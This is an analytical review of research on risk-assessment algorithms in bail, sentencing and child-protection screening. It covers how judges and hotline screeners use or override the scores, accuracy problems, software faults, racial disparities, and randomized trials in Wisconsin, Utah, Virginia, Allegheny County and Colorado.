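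Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad one thinks unnecessary cash bail is. For missed court dates, the commissioner alone is clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a missed date. For new violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35. The tool alone is not clearly better at any weighting tested, from 0.01 to 100. Dane County's framework, rather than the scores, may be partly at fault, because it determines which scores lead to cash bail.

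The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the same facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the commissioner and made more errors. This result is poor evidence about what a newer system with the full file would do, because current models are far more capable and Llama 3 was not given the police affidavit or any information from the hearing.

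Under this definition of accuracy, requiring cash bail is correct for anyone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, including the many people whom bail would not have stopped. A commissioner could therefore become more accurate without preventing any crime.

Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the data Imai and colleagues analyzed cover only one judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues used essentially the same early data. The 1,891 cases are enough to measure that judge's response fairly well, but not to show how much another judge's would differ.

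Raji and Liu also question whether showing officials a score in half of their cases reveals how they would behave if they saw it in all of them. People like to decide consistently, so an official who often has to work without the printout may learn to disregard it, and the trial would then understate the effect of full adoption. Raji and Liu add that officials may pay less attention to the tool over time, either because they see more high-risk ratings than they can act on or because they watch it make mistakes. Imai and colleagues tested whether the assignment of some cases affected decisions in others and found no evidence that it did, though that test can't show what would happen if the printout came with every case.

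### Utah: the same formula and harsher judges

A second trial, in four Utah counties, helps show which parts of the Dane County result were local. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 9,855 first arrests from that trial. Utah judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing or lawyers. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, for a randomly chosen half of defendants, the PSA. The researchers obtained all of this, so the record of what each judge knew is much better than in Dane County.

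In Utah, judges were harsher than the tool's recommendations. In 52.7 percent of all cases without the PSA, judges required cash bail although the tool's recommendation, which they had not seen, was to release the person without it. With the PSA, that share fell to 46.1 percent, and the share of people released without cash bail rose from 18.3 to 23.6 percent.

The same nine-factor formula made bail harsher for defendants with high scores in Wisconsin and more lenient overall in Utah. In both places decisions moved toward the recommendation, and whether that made bail harsher or more lenient depended on how judges had been deciding before and on the local framework. Nobody could have predicted either change from the formula's AUC.

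About 16 percent of people were arrested for a new crime within two years when the judge had no PSA, compared with about 17 percent when the judge had it. These percentages come from adding up the figures that Imai and colleagues report for each combination of decision and recommendation. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. This fits the idea that cash bail has little effect on behavior, because the share of people who avoided it rose by about 5 percentage points and crime did not clearly rise. But the figures are too imprecise to rule out an increase of about 2 points in the arrest rate, which would mean that roughly two in five of the extra releases led to an arrest that cash bail would have prevented.

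Poor sorting is a less convincing explanation in Utah, because the tool did separate safer people from riskier ones. In the group without the PSA, by the same calculation, about 13 percent of people with a release recommendation were arrested again, compared with about 22 percent of those without one.

The risk score could not distinguish defendants whom bail would restrain from those it would not, which is the main argument of Imai and colleagues. The score estimates what someone will do if released without cash bail. Two defendants can have the same score even though bail would stop one from offending and make no difference to the other, or even make the other more likely to offend. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would account for what happens under each possible decision, but they have not built one for courts to use.

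The analysis also shows how a tool can be useful even if it has no effect on outcomes. If cash bail seriously harms the people who must pay it or stay in jail, then Utah's judges did better with the PSA, because they imposed less of it. Someone who gives that harm little weight has no clear reason to prefer decisions made with the PSA or without it.

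## Which recommendations judges reject: sentencing in Virginia and bail overrides

The evidence on overrides in Dane County comes mostly from one official's decisions. Studies of felony sentencing in Virginia and of bail in a large mid-Atlantic city cover many judges and show which recommendations they reject and what happens when they do.

### A checkbox on Virginia's sentencing form

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission built a risk score to choose which ones. Virginia was the first state to put risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines for this purpose, according to *Judging Risk*, a study of how the state's judges use the tool.

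The tool, a points checklist like Kentucky's, went statewide in July 2002. It ranks people by their chance of a new felony conviction within three years. It applies to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's voluntary guidelines already recommend time behind bars. A prosecutor or probation officer fills it in. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more past terms in jail or prison add only 9.

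If the total falls below a cut-off, the officer ticks a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The alternative is probation or, for someone facing more than a year in prison, possibly a shorter jail term. The judge can ignore the recommendation. The form does not recommend harsher sentences for people with high scores.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants just above and just below the cut-off, who are nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, although judges followed it in only 44 percent of the cases where it was made.

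The tool did not reduce imprisonment overall. Stevenson and Doleac used a difference-in-differences comparison between eligible and ineligible defendants. In the online appendix (2023) to the published version, which covers about 64,600 cases, the estimated effect was a 1.0-point increase in the share of eligible defendants sent to jail or prison, with a standard error of 0.9. Court staff seem to have filled in the form for only about 70 percent of eligible defendants, which would dilute any effect, but the estimate is still an increase rather than a reduction.

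Judges apparently treated an unticked box as advice too. Some low scorers got lighter sentences than they would have before 2002, and high scorers got heavier ones, though the legislature had asked only for the lighter sentences.

Virginia's sentencing commission designed its separate tool for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences, by raising the top of the recommended range for people with high scores. Sentences did rise for people just above the first cut-off. But the 2019 working paper estimates that sentences across all rape convictions became about 24 percent shorter, because judges grew more lenient toward everyone else. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores protected judges from blame, as Albright proposed for Kentucky, and several judges told them so.

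### Why reoffending did not fall

Crime did not fall in Virginia, although its judges were now locking up more high scorers and fewer low scorers, with the same number of people behind bars. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the share of eligible defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. The data fit no change or a small increase, but not a large decrease.

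One likely reason for the lack of an effect in Dane County was that bail rarely changed what people did. That explanation fits Virginia poorly, because people in prison can't commit most crimes. In the working paper, defendants just above the cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years. An effect that large is hard to believe when the share locked up was only 6 percentage points higher, though some defendants also served longer. Still, there is no sign that prison made these defendants more likely to offend.

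The tool's poor predictions are part of the answer. Its AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, partly because it ranks people with similar crimes and records. A more complex model would hardly have helped. Stevenson and Doleac built a random forest with many more inputs, including race, but its AUC was only 0.591.

The other part is that judges did not want to use some of the information the tool used. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, which is why it adds so many points to the score. It is also a traditional reason for mercy, because courts regard young people as less responsible for what they do. In the working paper, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants with the same score and the same guidelines recommendation. This held with and without the tick.

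The appendix makes a similar comparison for sentence length, among people with the same risk score, guidelines recommendation and judge:

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23, compared with older | 23% shorter |
| Female, compared with male | 12% shorter |
| Unemployed, compared with employed | 7% shorter |
| Black, compared with other defendants | 12% longer |

These gaps barely changed when Stevenson and Doleac also accounted for the random forest's prediction, so the judges were not simply correcting the checklist with better information from the same records.

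### When an override is not an error

Suppose a judge knows that a 20-year-old has a 25 percent chance of committing another felony and a 40-year-old has a 15 percent chance. She sends the older man to jail and gives the younger one probation, because she thinks the younger man is less to blame and that jail would do him more lasting harm. She already knows these risks, so a more accurate score wouldn't change her mind. Her decision is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but it may not be if sentences should also reflect blame and harm.

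This matters for studies that estimate how much better an algorithm would do than judges. Such a study might count both of the judge's decisions as prediction errors, even though she predicted correctly and had a different goal. Stevenson and Doleac, in their published 2024 version, describe the pattern of overrides as "suggestive of alternative objectives". The pattern isn't conclusive, because some judges may wrongly believe that young defendants are less likely to reoffend, and researchers can't distinguish that belief from mercy using sentencing records.

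Overrides also kept some low scorers behind bars. In the appendix's simulations, the share of eligible defendants behind bars would have fallen by about 19 points if every low scorer had avoided jail and prison, and by about 7 points if those facing prison had instead served a year in jail. But in the working paper's simulation, full compliance also raises the incarceration rate of people under 23 by 15 points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points, because judges made exceptions.

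The unequal treatment of Black defendants is much harder to defend as mercy. The tool itself also favored white defendants, who were 11 percentage points more likely to get a tick than Black defendants with the same recommended prison sentence. Past incarceration and employment were the two largest sources of that gap.

Even so, the working paper finds no change in racial disparities across the state. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so a tool that also treated them more harshly did not necessarily widen the gap. But the estimates can't rule out a 12 percent relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. Among the half of judges who responded most to the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, since judges who use the tool heavily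 may differ in other ways.

As in Kentucky, the effect faded. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low scorers whom judges diverted fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. Judges may have decided that the tool wasn't useful (one told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics"), or the effects of training and novelty may have worn off.

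### Grading the overrides of 62 bail judges

Bail is a better test of whether overrides are mistakes, because the law gives judges a narrower aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases from the mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. They usually decide before the hearing, from a report that contains two risk scores, a recommendation and some facts the algorithm doesn't use. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

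A raw comparison between judges and the algorithm would be unfair, since a judge who releases more people will usually see more trouble even if she ranks them perfectly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates count only released defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, and 16 percent of those miss court or are arrested. The algorithm's version releases the 80 percent with the lowest scores. If 14 percent of that group would miss court or be arrested, the judge's difference is 2 percentage points. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers to release more people has a difference of zero.

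Selective labels are a problem here too, because the algorithm would release some people the judge jailed. The rotating shift schedule offers a way around this because it assigns defendants to judges almost at random within a shift and period. Some judges release nearly everyone the algorithm rates as low risk, so their records come close to showing how that whole group would behave. Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, draw a straight line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeat this for different risk cut-offs.

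Angelova and colleagues find that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better, both in their 2023 working paper and in the final version in the *Review of Economic Studies*. In the working paper, judges' misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, a difference of about 15 percent of the average rate. They also estimate there that 69 percent of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of people.

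The comparison with a lottery is uncertain because its standard error is 14 points and it depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would get into trouble if judges released everyone. Among the 83 percent whom judges released, the rate was 15.9 percent. If these figures are exact, only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have got into trouble, so judges were jailing safer people than they released. But the margin of error on the 14.7 percent is wide enough that the jailed defendants could have been somewhat riskier. Releasing everyone would increase the number of missed court dates and arrests, even if it lowered the rate.

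The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. It held when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost. It also held within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, so these judges probably weren't mainly being lenient with young defendants, as Virginia's judges were.

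### What the better judges paid attention to

The better judges did not get their results by following the algorithm more. The two groups overrode it about equally often, at similar points in the range of scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts it used. They differed in how they used everything else:

- The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were readier than the better judges to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both were signs of higher risk.
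- With the risk score held constant, the weaker judges set money bail about 10 points more often. The better judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with the victim.
- After hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, the weaker judges cut their release rate by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly moved.

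In a survey of the judges in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024), the weaker group put more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better group cared more about drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set for release, such as treatment or supervision. If these conditions prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at deciding whom to release, and the method doesn't separate the two skills.

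A court could not easily use these results to decide which judges may override. Only about six of the 62 judges would be among the better ones, and the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them reliably. The differences between judges do last, since performance in the first half of a judge's cases helped predict performance in the second half. But experience, party and a law degree did not predict who did well. The only characteristic that did was past police work, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

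### Too much deference, or too little

Virginia's judges rejected more than half of diversion recommendations, and the city's judges rejected more than half of recommendations to detain. These rates make it implausible that judges defer to risk scores wholesale, as critics often fear. Supporters of the scores complain that judges lose the benefits by overriding them.

Judges do defer at the cut-offs, though. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, much more than the small difference in risk would justify. In Virginia, one extra point on a checklist could mean a longer sentence. A defendant near a cut-off has good reason to worry about deference even if judges reject most recommendations.

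The complaint about wasted benefits has support from *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) from the research organization RAND. Some judges followed fewer than 40 percent of recommendations to release, and others followed more than 70 percent. Judges who often followed these recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, with no difference in reoffending and smaller racial disparities in detention. When judges departed from the tool, they often did so because they gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge.

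Anwar and colleagues conclude that more compliance would mean more releases without harming public safety. Their comparison is good evidence for releasing more people but weaker evidence for using the tool, because lenient judges who ignore the score could produce the same results. A judge who releases nearly everyone will follow nearly every recommendation to release, whether or not she has read it. Recommendations to detain are different, because following the tool every time in Dane County would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on many more people.

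*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* describes judges using scores selectively, which suggests that a judge who cites a score may not be following it. The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges for the study, and hearings in their courts typically lasted about five minutes. A judge who has already decided on detention can cite a high score and move on to the next case, and this will appear in the court's data as agreement with the tool. Esthappan also cites a national survey in which 79 percent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. That is far more agreement than the Virginia records show, though the survey concerned bail rather than sentencing and relied on judges' own accounts.

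Elections can also affect whether judges follow recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct rates had barely changed.

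## The Allegheny child-abuse hotline

At Allegheny County's child-protection hotline, researchers can sometimes tell whether the tool had made a mistake when a screener overrode it. They can rarely tell this when a judge overrides a recommendation. Until February 2019, a software fault gave the hotline's screeners some scores that differed from what the county's model should have produced, and the correct scores became available later. Researchers have also used the county's records to study whether the tool made the treatment of Black and white families more equal.

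### From the call to the score

Handling a call takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report for the supervisor, according to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*. After recording the allegation and entering everyone in the household, the screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. She can recommend closing the report, investigating it, or a "field screen", in which staff check on the child before deciding whether to investigate fully. Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) lists reasons for a field screen, such as a child aged three or younger. (DHS is the county's Department of Human Services.)

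Before the county adopted the tool, one screener might treat a father's recent arrest as a reason to investigate, while another might never look it up. According to Allegheny County DHS, screeners in those years accepted almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. These risk levels presumably come from the model's scores, so the figures show that screeners disagreed with the model but not whether they were wrong.

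The second version of the model, introduced in late 2018, draws on child-welfare, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and addiction treatment, and birth records. According to Allegheny County's methodology report, the model uses 126 of 451 candidate variables to predict court-ordered removal. The developers divided the predictions into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5 percent of predicted risk.

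The screener sees only the highest score in the household, so one child scoring 18 to 20 is enough to trigger the default to investigate. As a result, the default applies to 24 percent of reports, although 15 percent of children's scores fall in that range. A supervisor who reverses the default has to give a written reason.

The developers could train the model only on the 45,801 records (out of 82,211) in which staff had investigated, which is another case of selective labels. The model therefore has less data on the kinds of report that screeners usually closed. Its AUC was 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children. The AUC originally published for the first version, 0.77 to 0.78, was too high because some siblings were split between the training and test data.

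### Why the county stopped predicting repeat calls

The first version contained two models. One predicted removal from home, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county closed the first report. The screener saw the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat report, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, the screen showed 15.

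About half of the children reported from 2010 to 2014 were reported again within two years, while only 9 percent were placed outside the home. But a repeat call shows only that somebody phoned again, and parents fighting over custody may phone often. Allegheny County also found that Black children are more overrepresented in incoming calls than at any later stage, so a model that predicts calls tends to give them higher scores. Screeners thought many reports with high repeat-call scores didn't need an investigation. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the repeat-call model added nothing to the removal model.

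The county dropped the repeat-call model from the second version of the tool. A good AUC would not have justified keeping it, since a model can predict repeat calls accurately and still lead the county to investigate custody disputes. Removing a child from the home is also a decision made within the system, but it is a closer proxy for serious harm.

### Wrong scores on the screen

The software fault caused some of the live database queries that fed the model to wrongly return zero. A household with several earlier investigations could look as if it had none, so most of the wrong scores were too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the county's system. Testing the model on stored records would not have found the problem, because those records were correct.

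*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study how screeners respond to bad scores. Its data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, all of which staff were free to accept or close. For each report after the launch, the data include both the score the screener saw and the score the model would have produced from the right inputs. I will call the second the correct score, though it is only the model's estimate and may be far from the child's real risk.

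Screeners changed which reports they accepted in response to the tool. They still accepted about 45 percent overall, probably because the agency investigates as many as it has staff for. The share accepted rose from 58 to 71 percent among reports whose correct score was high enough to trigger the default, and fell among reports with low and moderate scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then compared reports that had similar scores on the screen but different correct scores. If screeners had relied on the screen alone, they would have accepted these reports at the same rate, but the rates differed. When the screen showed 11 to 15, they accepted almost 60 percent of the reports whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. They accepted 66 percent of all reports that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 percent of those marked because of the fault.

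This is good evidence that screeners used other information, but much weaker evidence that they noticed the scores were wrong. Suppose two reports both show a score of 12, but one family has no history and the other has three earlier investigations that the query missed. A screener who reads the files and never looks at the score will be more likely to accept the second report, and in the data she will appear to have corrected the tool. Interviews by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, which Allegheny County DHS summarizes, make it less likely that screeners noticed the errors. Screeners did not know which data went into the score, and some reran the tool with slightly different information to try to work it out.

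Cheng and Chouldechova used later data and got a similar result. Among reports with the same displayed score, staff accepted those whose scores were too low more often than those whose scores were correct, by 27 percentage points. The difference fell to 12 points after adjusting for the month, the supervisor and recorded facts such as the allegations. So a good part of the apparent correction came from things that anyone handling the call would have known.

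The results of the investigations suggest that the screeners who accepted these reports were picking out families who needed attention. Investigators, who never saw a score, opened a case for more than half of the accepted reports whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, compared with 15 percent of other accepted reports in that range. However, investigators also know a family's history, which may influence them in the same way it influences screeners.

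Families whose scores were mistakenly too high got less protection. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, below the top range, staff accepted these reports about as often as reports that had correctly received the same score. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the acceptance rate was only about 4 points lower after adjustment. Screeners may worry more about missing an abused child than about an unnecessary visit, and they may also find it harder to notice when a family's record is less serious than its score implies.

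Among reports that should have triggered the default, staff accepted about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. This makes it hard to explain why the share accepted rose from 58 to 71 percent when the tool arrived. Perhaps the training, or having to enter everyone in the household, made screeners read the records more carefully. Or the families whose scores the fault lowered may have had histories alarming enough to make up for the missing warning. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

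The screeners also had advantages that staff elsewhere may lack. They had taken the call and could open the full records, and many had learned the job without the tool's score. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

### Senior and junior screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova studied that question using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They counted 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, and 16 junior screeners, who had started afterward and handled at least 300. Another 49 people, mostly temporary staff, handled about a quarter of the reports.

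Senior screeners accepted more reports at every score. Junior screeners followed the score a little more closely. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of acceptance by about 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 points with a junior one. The gap between the two groups therefore shrinks as the score rises:

junior rate − senior rate = −9.95 + 0.31 × score (in percentage points)

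Junior screeners were almost 10 percentage points less likely than senior screeners to accept a report with a score of 1, and about 4 percentage points less likely to accept one with a score of 20.

Nobody knows which group made better decisions, since the study had no good measure of actual maltreatment. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, which could explain part of the difference in acceptance rates. The study included only 11 senior screeners, and their habits may not be typical of experienced staff.

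Junior and senior screeners handled the faulty scores about equally well. When a score was too low and did not trigger the default, junior screeners' acceptance rate was about 15 percentage points higher than when the score was correct, and senior screeners' was about 14 points higher. This partly answers De-Arteaga and colleagues' question, because new staff who had never worked without the tool still looked beyond it, at least while they had the full records in front of them.

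If the groups differ because one learned the job before 2016, anyone evaluating the tool over several years will see the office accept fewer reports and follow the score more closely as older staff leave, even if the county never changes the model.

### Two comparisons of the racial gap

About 13 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but around half of the reports to the hotline involve a Black child. Before the tool, screeners were also about 11 percentage points more likely to accept a neglect report if it involved a Black child.

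Two research groups have reached conclusions that sound opposed. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied screeners' decisions, interviewed the screeners, and concluded in 2022 that the screeners reduce racial disparities in the algorithm's decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues concluded that the algorithm reduces racial disparities in the screeners' decisions.

Both findings can be true because the studies make different comparisons. Cheng's group compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the algorithm automatically. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this alternative is theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared screeners' decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Suppose the racial gap would be 15 points with the algorithm alone, 11 with screeners alone, and 8 with both (these numbers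 are invented). The combined gap is smaller than either of the others, so both comparisons would show a reduction. A county deciding whether to buy the tool should compare 11 with 8, while one deciding whether to let staff override it should compare 15 with 8.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison of reports about Black and white children before and after August 2016. For removals, they also subtracted any change in the racial gap among abuse reports that the county must always investigate. This helps to exclude the effects of other events, such as the opioid crisis, that affected Black and white families differently.

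| Outcome | Gap before the tool | Reduction | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report accepted, no adjustment | 10.9 points | 3.3 points | 31% |
| Report accepted, similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | 3.1 points | 48% |
| Report accepted, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | 6.0 points | 65% |
| Child removed within three months | 3.5 points | 1.7 points | 48% |

The fall in removals is the least certain of these results, since it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The screening gap shrank most among high-scoring families, where the default to investigate applies. Before the tool, screeners closed reports about high-scoring white families more often than reports about high-scoring Black families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the default took effect, acceptance rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children. Part of the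 gain in equality therefore came from investigating more white families, which may not please people who think the county investigates too many families.

According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' year-by-year estimates, the overall gap in screening fell in the tool's first year and then grew back, but the reduction lasted among high-scoring families. It may have lasted because these families were subject to a default that a supervisor had to reverse in writing. Kentucky and Virginia had no such default, and their recommendations also lost much of their effect over time.

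Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who built the tool and co-wrote the study, disclose that they still work with the county on other projects. The county did not commission the study, and its design is reasonable, but they have an interest in the result. Other studies offer some support. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap narrowed slightly but concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor increased disparities. (One of those colleagues, Chouldechova, had earlier written a paper on the tool with Vaithianathan.) A Stanford team hired by the county estimated that the tool and the changes around it closed 32 percent of the racial gap in investigations and all of the gap in removals. However, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) does not mark either figure as statistically significant, and the "after" period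 ran from October 2019 to March 2021, mostly during the pandemic.

Allegheny County DHS quotes reductions of 83 percent in the screening gap for the highest-risk reports and 73 percent in the gap for removals. Both figures come from a 2023 draft of this research by Rittenhouse and colleagues. The April 2024 version reports smaller reductions of 65 and 48 percent.

In 2019, after the county had repaired the fault, screeners still accepted reports about Black children at a rate 5.5 percentage points higher than reports about white children with the same score. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the gap fell to 0.7 points, indistinguishable from zero, after also accounting for the allegations and other recorded facts. This suggests that screeners were not treating otherwise identical reports differently by race. But Cheng and Chouldechova warn that the score rests on historical records, which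 may already reflect unequal treatment, and that adjusting for the score can hide this inequality.

### Families who leave more records

The tool's critics object mainly to the records it uses. The county's data include parents who use public mental health services but may not include those who see a private therapist. Even if two families behave the same way, the one that used the public service may get a higher score and a visit from an investigator. The critics fear that this penalizes families for having asked for help.

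The Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that the tool had at times used data on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that many disabled people receive, and on diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders. Traci LaLiberte, a child-welfare researcher at the University of Minnesota, objected that such data measure traits people can't change rather than how they treat their children.

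The county replied that the disability data, when included, are "predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents may need additional support. It also pointed out that hotline staff can always override the tool and that a different worker investigates. Another defense is that screeners could already see the same records, so even without the tool, a history of using public services could count against a family, depending on which screener took the call.

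These replies don't fully answer the objection. High accuracy doesn't show whether public-service records predict removal because these families' children are in more danger, or because officials watch the families more closely and so find more reasons to remove a child. Screeners' access to the records is a stronger reply, but a tool that weighs every record in every case may give a family's history more weight than a busy screener would.

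Allegheny County's best evidence that the scores predict harm comes from outside the child-welfare system. The tool's developers linked the scores to records from the hospital that most local children use, whatever their parents' income. According to the county, the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a report scored as high-risk as after other reports. The scores therefore track a kind of harm that is recorded independently of caseworkers' decisions. The link was weaker for Black children, with an odds ratio of 1.41 against 1.89 for other children, so a high score is less informative about a Black child's risk of injury.

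The developers also checked whether the risk score predicted cancer visits, which a measure of abuse should not do. Across all children there was no clear link. Among non-Black children, however, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report (confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43, where 1 means no difference). This may be chance, since it is one odd result among several. Or high-scoring children in this group may be sicker or use the hospital more in general, which would also explain part of the link between scores and injuries.

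In 2018 the second version stopped using public-benefit records and most mental health diagnoses. The methodology report attributes this change to a technical problem rather than to the critics' objections: the definitions in the county's databases had changed and no longer matched the data used to build the model. The developers planned to restore more mental health information in a different form. The second version still included whether each person had used any mental health or addiction service, and how recently.

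Several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool in the fall of 2022. The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that lawyers in the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had been examining whether the tool discriminates against disabled people, and had encouraged some of the complaints. One complaint came from a lawyer for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. The department declined to comment, and the county said it had not heard from the department. No finding appears to have become public since.

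### The tool in 2026

Allegheny County was still using the tool at its hotline in late October 2026, according to its website, which didn't give the version or the cut-offs. In the most recent detailed description, from the county's Department of Human Services in April 2024, the default to investigate is essentially the same as before.

By then, the county had greatly widened the rule for closing reports by default. In the second version's original design, the rule covered scores below 11 if every child was at least 12 years old, about 4 percent of reports. By 2024, it covered scores up to 12 if every child was at least 7. The studies of the wrong scores and of senior and junior screeners used data from 2019 or earlier, and Rittenhouse and colleagues' main estimates stop in September 2019, just before the county first widened the rule. These studies therefore provide little evidence about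 how often screeners now close a report because the tool recommends it, or what happens to those children.

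## Four field studies of risk scores in child protection

The studies of Allegheny's hotline mostly measure staff decisions, and none of them randomly assigned the tool. Four newer studies cover other counties, and two of them report randomized trials, but their results seem to conflict. One trial found that children had fewer injuries even though staff did not investigate more of the high-scoring cases. The other found changes mainly among high-scoring cases. The remaining two studies found that staff made much the same decisions as before.

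Three of the four tools are closely related to Allegheny's. Rhema Vaithianathan's Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand helped build them for counties in the western United States. Each scores the risk of removal from home on the same scale of 1 to 20. None uses the new allegation, so a first report about a badly injured child can get a low score. They also lack Allegheny's default to investigate.

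In these three counties, a small team of caseworkers and a supervisor reads each report, looks up the family's history, and decides together whether to send an investigator. In Douglas County, Colorado, this took about 12 minutes per report on average.

### Measuring harm with hospital records

Grimon and Mills ran their trial on 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see, and a household that was reported again stayed in the same group. Teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

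An agency's own records are an imperfect measure of whether children are safer, because a tool that changes whom the agency visits also changes what the agency finds and records. Grimon and Mills instead used statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each report to avoid counting medical care that an investigator had arranged. They combined six kinds of hospital visit into a "harm index", weighting each equally.

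| Outcome | Average without the score | Effect of access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Urgent visits per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits with an injury | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.08 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with diagnosed maltreatment | 0.01 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Child in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

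The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The p-value for the fall in injuries is slightly above 0.05, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise.

The two remaining parts of the index, avoidable emergency visits and deliberate injuries, also fell, but neither change was statistically significant on its own. It is somewhat reassuring that all six parts fell, though the categories overlap. A technical problem provided a better check, because teams tried and failed to open the score for 11 percent of the children assigned to it. Those children fared about the same as the children whose teams were never supposed to see it.

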